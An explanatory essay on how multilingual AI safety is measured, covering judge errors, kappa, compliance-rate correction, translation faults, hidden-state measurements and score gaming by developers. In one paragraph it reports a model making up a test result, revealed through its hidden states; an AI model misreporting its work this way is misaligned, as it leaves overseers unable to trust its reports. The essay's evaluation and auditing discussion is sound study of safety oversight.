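Judges seem to make models look safer than they are. In the joint test, the judge often accepted harmful content that followed a warning. The Cantonese annotators found that it also accepted answers that encouraged harmful ideas without giving detailed steps. The judge that Aziz and colleagues used on other models also overcounted refusals. These errors can hide a serious problem. In Telugu, the judge and the annotators disagreed on 15% of answers. If the judge labelled 5% of answers unsafe, and every disagreement was over an unsafe answer it had accepted,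 the true unsafe rate would be 20%.

High overall agreement can also be misleading when unsafe answers are rare. If 5% of answers are unsafe, a judge that calls every answer safe agrees with humans 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that calls everything safe has a kappa of 0, and a perfect judge has a kappa of 1.

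*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* reports good agreement between its judge and two human evaluators, with a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83. But the evaluators labelled only 30 answers in each language. If the judge got 28 of 30 right in one language, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 79% to 98%. Native speakers read the answers only in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. For the other languages, including Swahili and Javanese, the evaluators relied on Google Translate.

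Most research using automated judges pays little attention to these languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched an archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mentioned such judges. Only 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings, and four of those concerned safety or toxicity. It also found that researchers tended to trust the judges too much, and that only one of the 33 papers combined verdicts from several judges.

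If people have measured a judge's errors in a language, a standard formula can correct the compliance rate:

true rate = (m − f) / (h − f)

where m is the share of answers that the judge labels as compliance, h is the share of truly compliant answers that it catches, and f is the share of other answers that it wrongly labels as compliance. Suppose m is 20% and f is 5% in two languages. If the judge catches 90% of compliant answers in one language and 40% in the other, the true rates are about 18% and 43%. Estimating h requires native speakers to find and label a good number of compliant answers, which is slow if the model usually refuses.

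Another option is to translate answers into English before judging them. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which translating text before classifying it detected toxic content better than multilingual classifiers did in most low-resource languages.

Measurements of separation don't need a judge, because their labels describe the prompts rather than the answers. This makes them a useful check where the judge is unreliable. If a judge labels almost no answers in a language as compliant, but harmful prompts score far lower in that language than in English, native speakers should read the answers.

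### What developers and governments test now

The Frontier Model Forum's brief says that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages. Because nobody can test thousands of languages in depth, it suggests dividing them into tiers, with full testing for the top tier and at least a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages. It advises developers to check judges separately in each language and report results by language rather than as one overall score.

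The brief recommends choosing languages partly by how likely attackers are to exploit weak protection in them, but it doesn't explain how to estimate this before testing. Geometric measurements could help with that estimate, though the brief doesn't mention internal measurements.

The government institutes chose a mix of higher- and lower-resource languages in which they had fluent experts. This was sensible for a study of testing methods, but a sample chosen this way can't show where protection is weakest. The institutes analysed only the models' answers, though they could also have examined the hidden states because both models in the joint test had openly available weights.

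Anthropic pools the results for its seven test languages. Its September 2026 system card reports that Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests when tested without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation). If every language had the same number of requests, the rate could be about 94.67% in all seven, or 96.3% in six and 85% in the seventh.

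Anthropic does study its models' hidden states for other purposes. In the same system card, it describes a tool that turns a hidden state into a written explanation, which it used to look for a model's unstated motives. In one example, the explanations indicated that the model's hidden states contained the information that it had made up a test result. Anthropic doesn't report in the card that it used hidden states to compare languages or to choose which ones to test.

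### Choosing layers and checking translations

Developers might be able to get almost any result by choosing the right layer, so results in low-resource languages shouldn't influence the choice. Aziz and colleagues measured harmfulness at the layer where removing the harmfulness direction most reduced refusals in high-resource languages, which was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. Developers should choose the layer in the same way and also report the other layers, since the signal may peak elsewhere in some languages. For retrieval, they can avoid the choice by averaging over all layers, which generally worked best for Kargaran and colleagues.

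Translation errors are harder to avoid. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, native speakers checked 945 translated prompts from MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful requests. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, so 11% were faulty. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". A model has no reason to refuse that request, and its harmfulness score should be low, so safety behaviour in that language would look weaker than it is.

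An error like this leads to an unnecessary test, but translation can also hide a weakness. Translated sentences often follow the English wording closely, so they may be closer to English in the model's hidden states than natural writing is. This would make alignment look better than it is. Including some sentences first written in the other language and then translated into English would reduce this problem.

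Even a correct translation can change whether a request is harmful. The joint test's Cantonese answers were judged by Canadian standards. A prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* stopped being a valid test because the copyright had expired in Canada, so a low harmfulness score for that prompt would be correct.

### Models with closed weights

Outside auditors can't measure the hidden states of most leading models. They could ask the developer to run an agreed set of sentences through the model and share the scores, but they would have to trust the result or supervise the process. Measurements from an open model are a poor substitute, because two models can represent the same language differently.

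*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* offers a statistical model that needs only answers:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The parameter θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. The parameter β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the language's overall difficulty, and τ is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. Finally, α is how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

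Suppose α is 1, θ is 3 and β is 1. In English, where the other terms are zero, the probability of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88%. If γ and τ together add 1.5 in another language and δ is zero, the probability falls to σ(0.5), or 62%.

When the researchers left out all the answers in one language, the statistical model still predicted which of them would be unsafe, with an AUC of 0.875. This is useful for choosing prompts, but it doesn't show that the method can rank untested languages, because it can't estimate the terms specific to a language without any answers in it. The accuracy presumably comes from estimates of which models and prompts are risky in general. For a closed model, an auditor would learn more about a language by testing some prompts in it.

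### Changes after the measurement

A warning can become outdated when a developer trains the model further. Lemofouet and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning a model on new languages weakened its safety, even though the training examples were harmless. Such training might align a language more closely with English, and so improve its retrieval score, while making refusals less reliable. Developers should repeat the harmless-sentence measurements, which take little compute, after each round of training and run a small test of refusals alongside them.

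Safety can also change without any training. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's consumer website, Claude Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, so the share of harmful responses fell by a factor of about 11. Measurements made without the system prompt would not have predicted this improvement. They also can't show how well separate safety classifiers work in each language, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

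### Training to improve the score

If regulators or customers started to rely on alignment scores, developers might train models to raise them. They could already do this with a training method described by Lemofouet and colleagues, which rewards a model for internally representing a text and its translations similarly. The method was designed to make safety training carry over between languages and reportedly worked, so training on geometry can be worthwhile.

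A score is weaker evidence about refusals once a developer has trained on it. A model could learn to place translations of encyclopaedia sentences close together without getting better at refusing harmful requests, much as better tokenisers improved alignment but not transfer. An auditor could keep the test sentences secret and replace them regularly, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends for safety tests in general. That would prevent a developer from training on those sentences, but the developer could still raise alignment on ordinary text without changing refusals. If a developer reports a large rise in alignment, the auditor should ask for refusal rates in the same languages from before and after the change.
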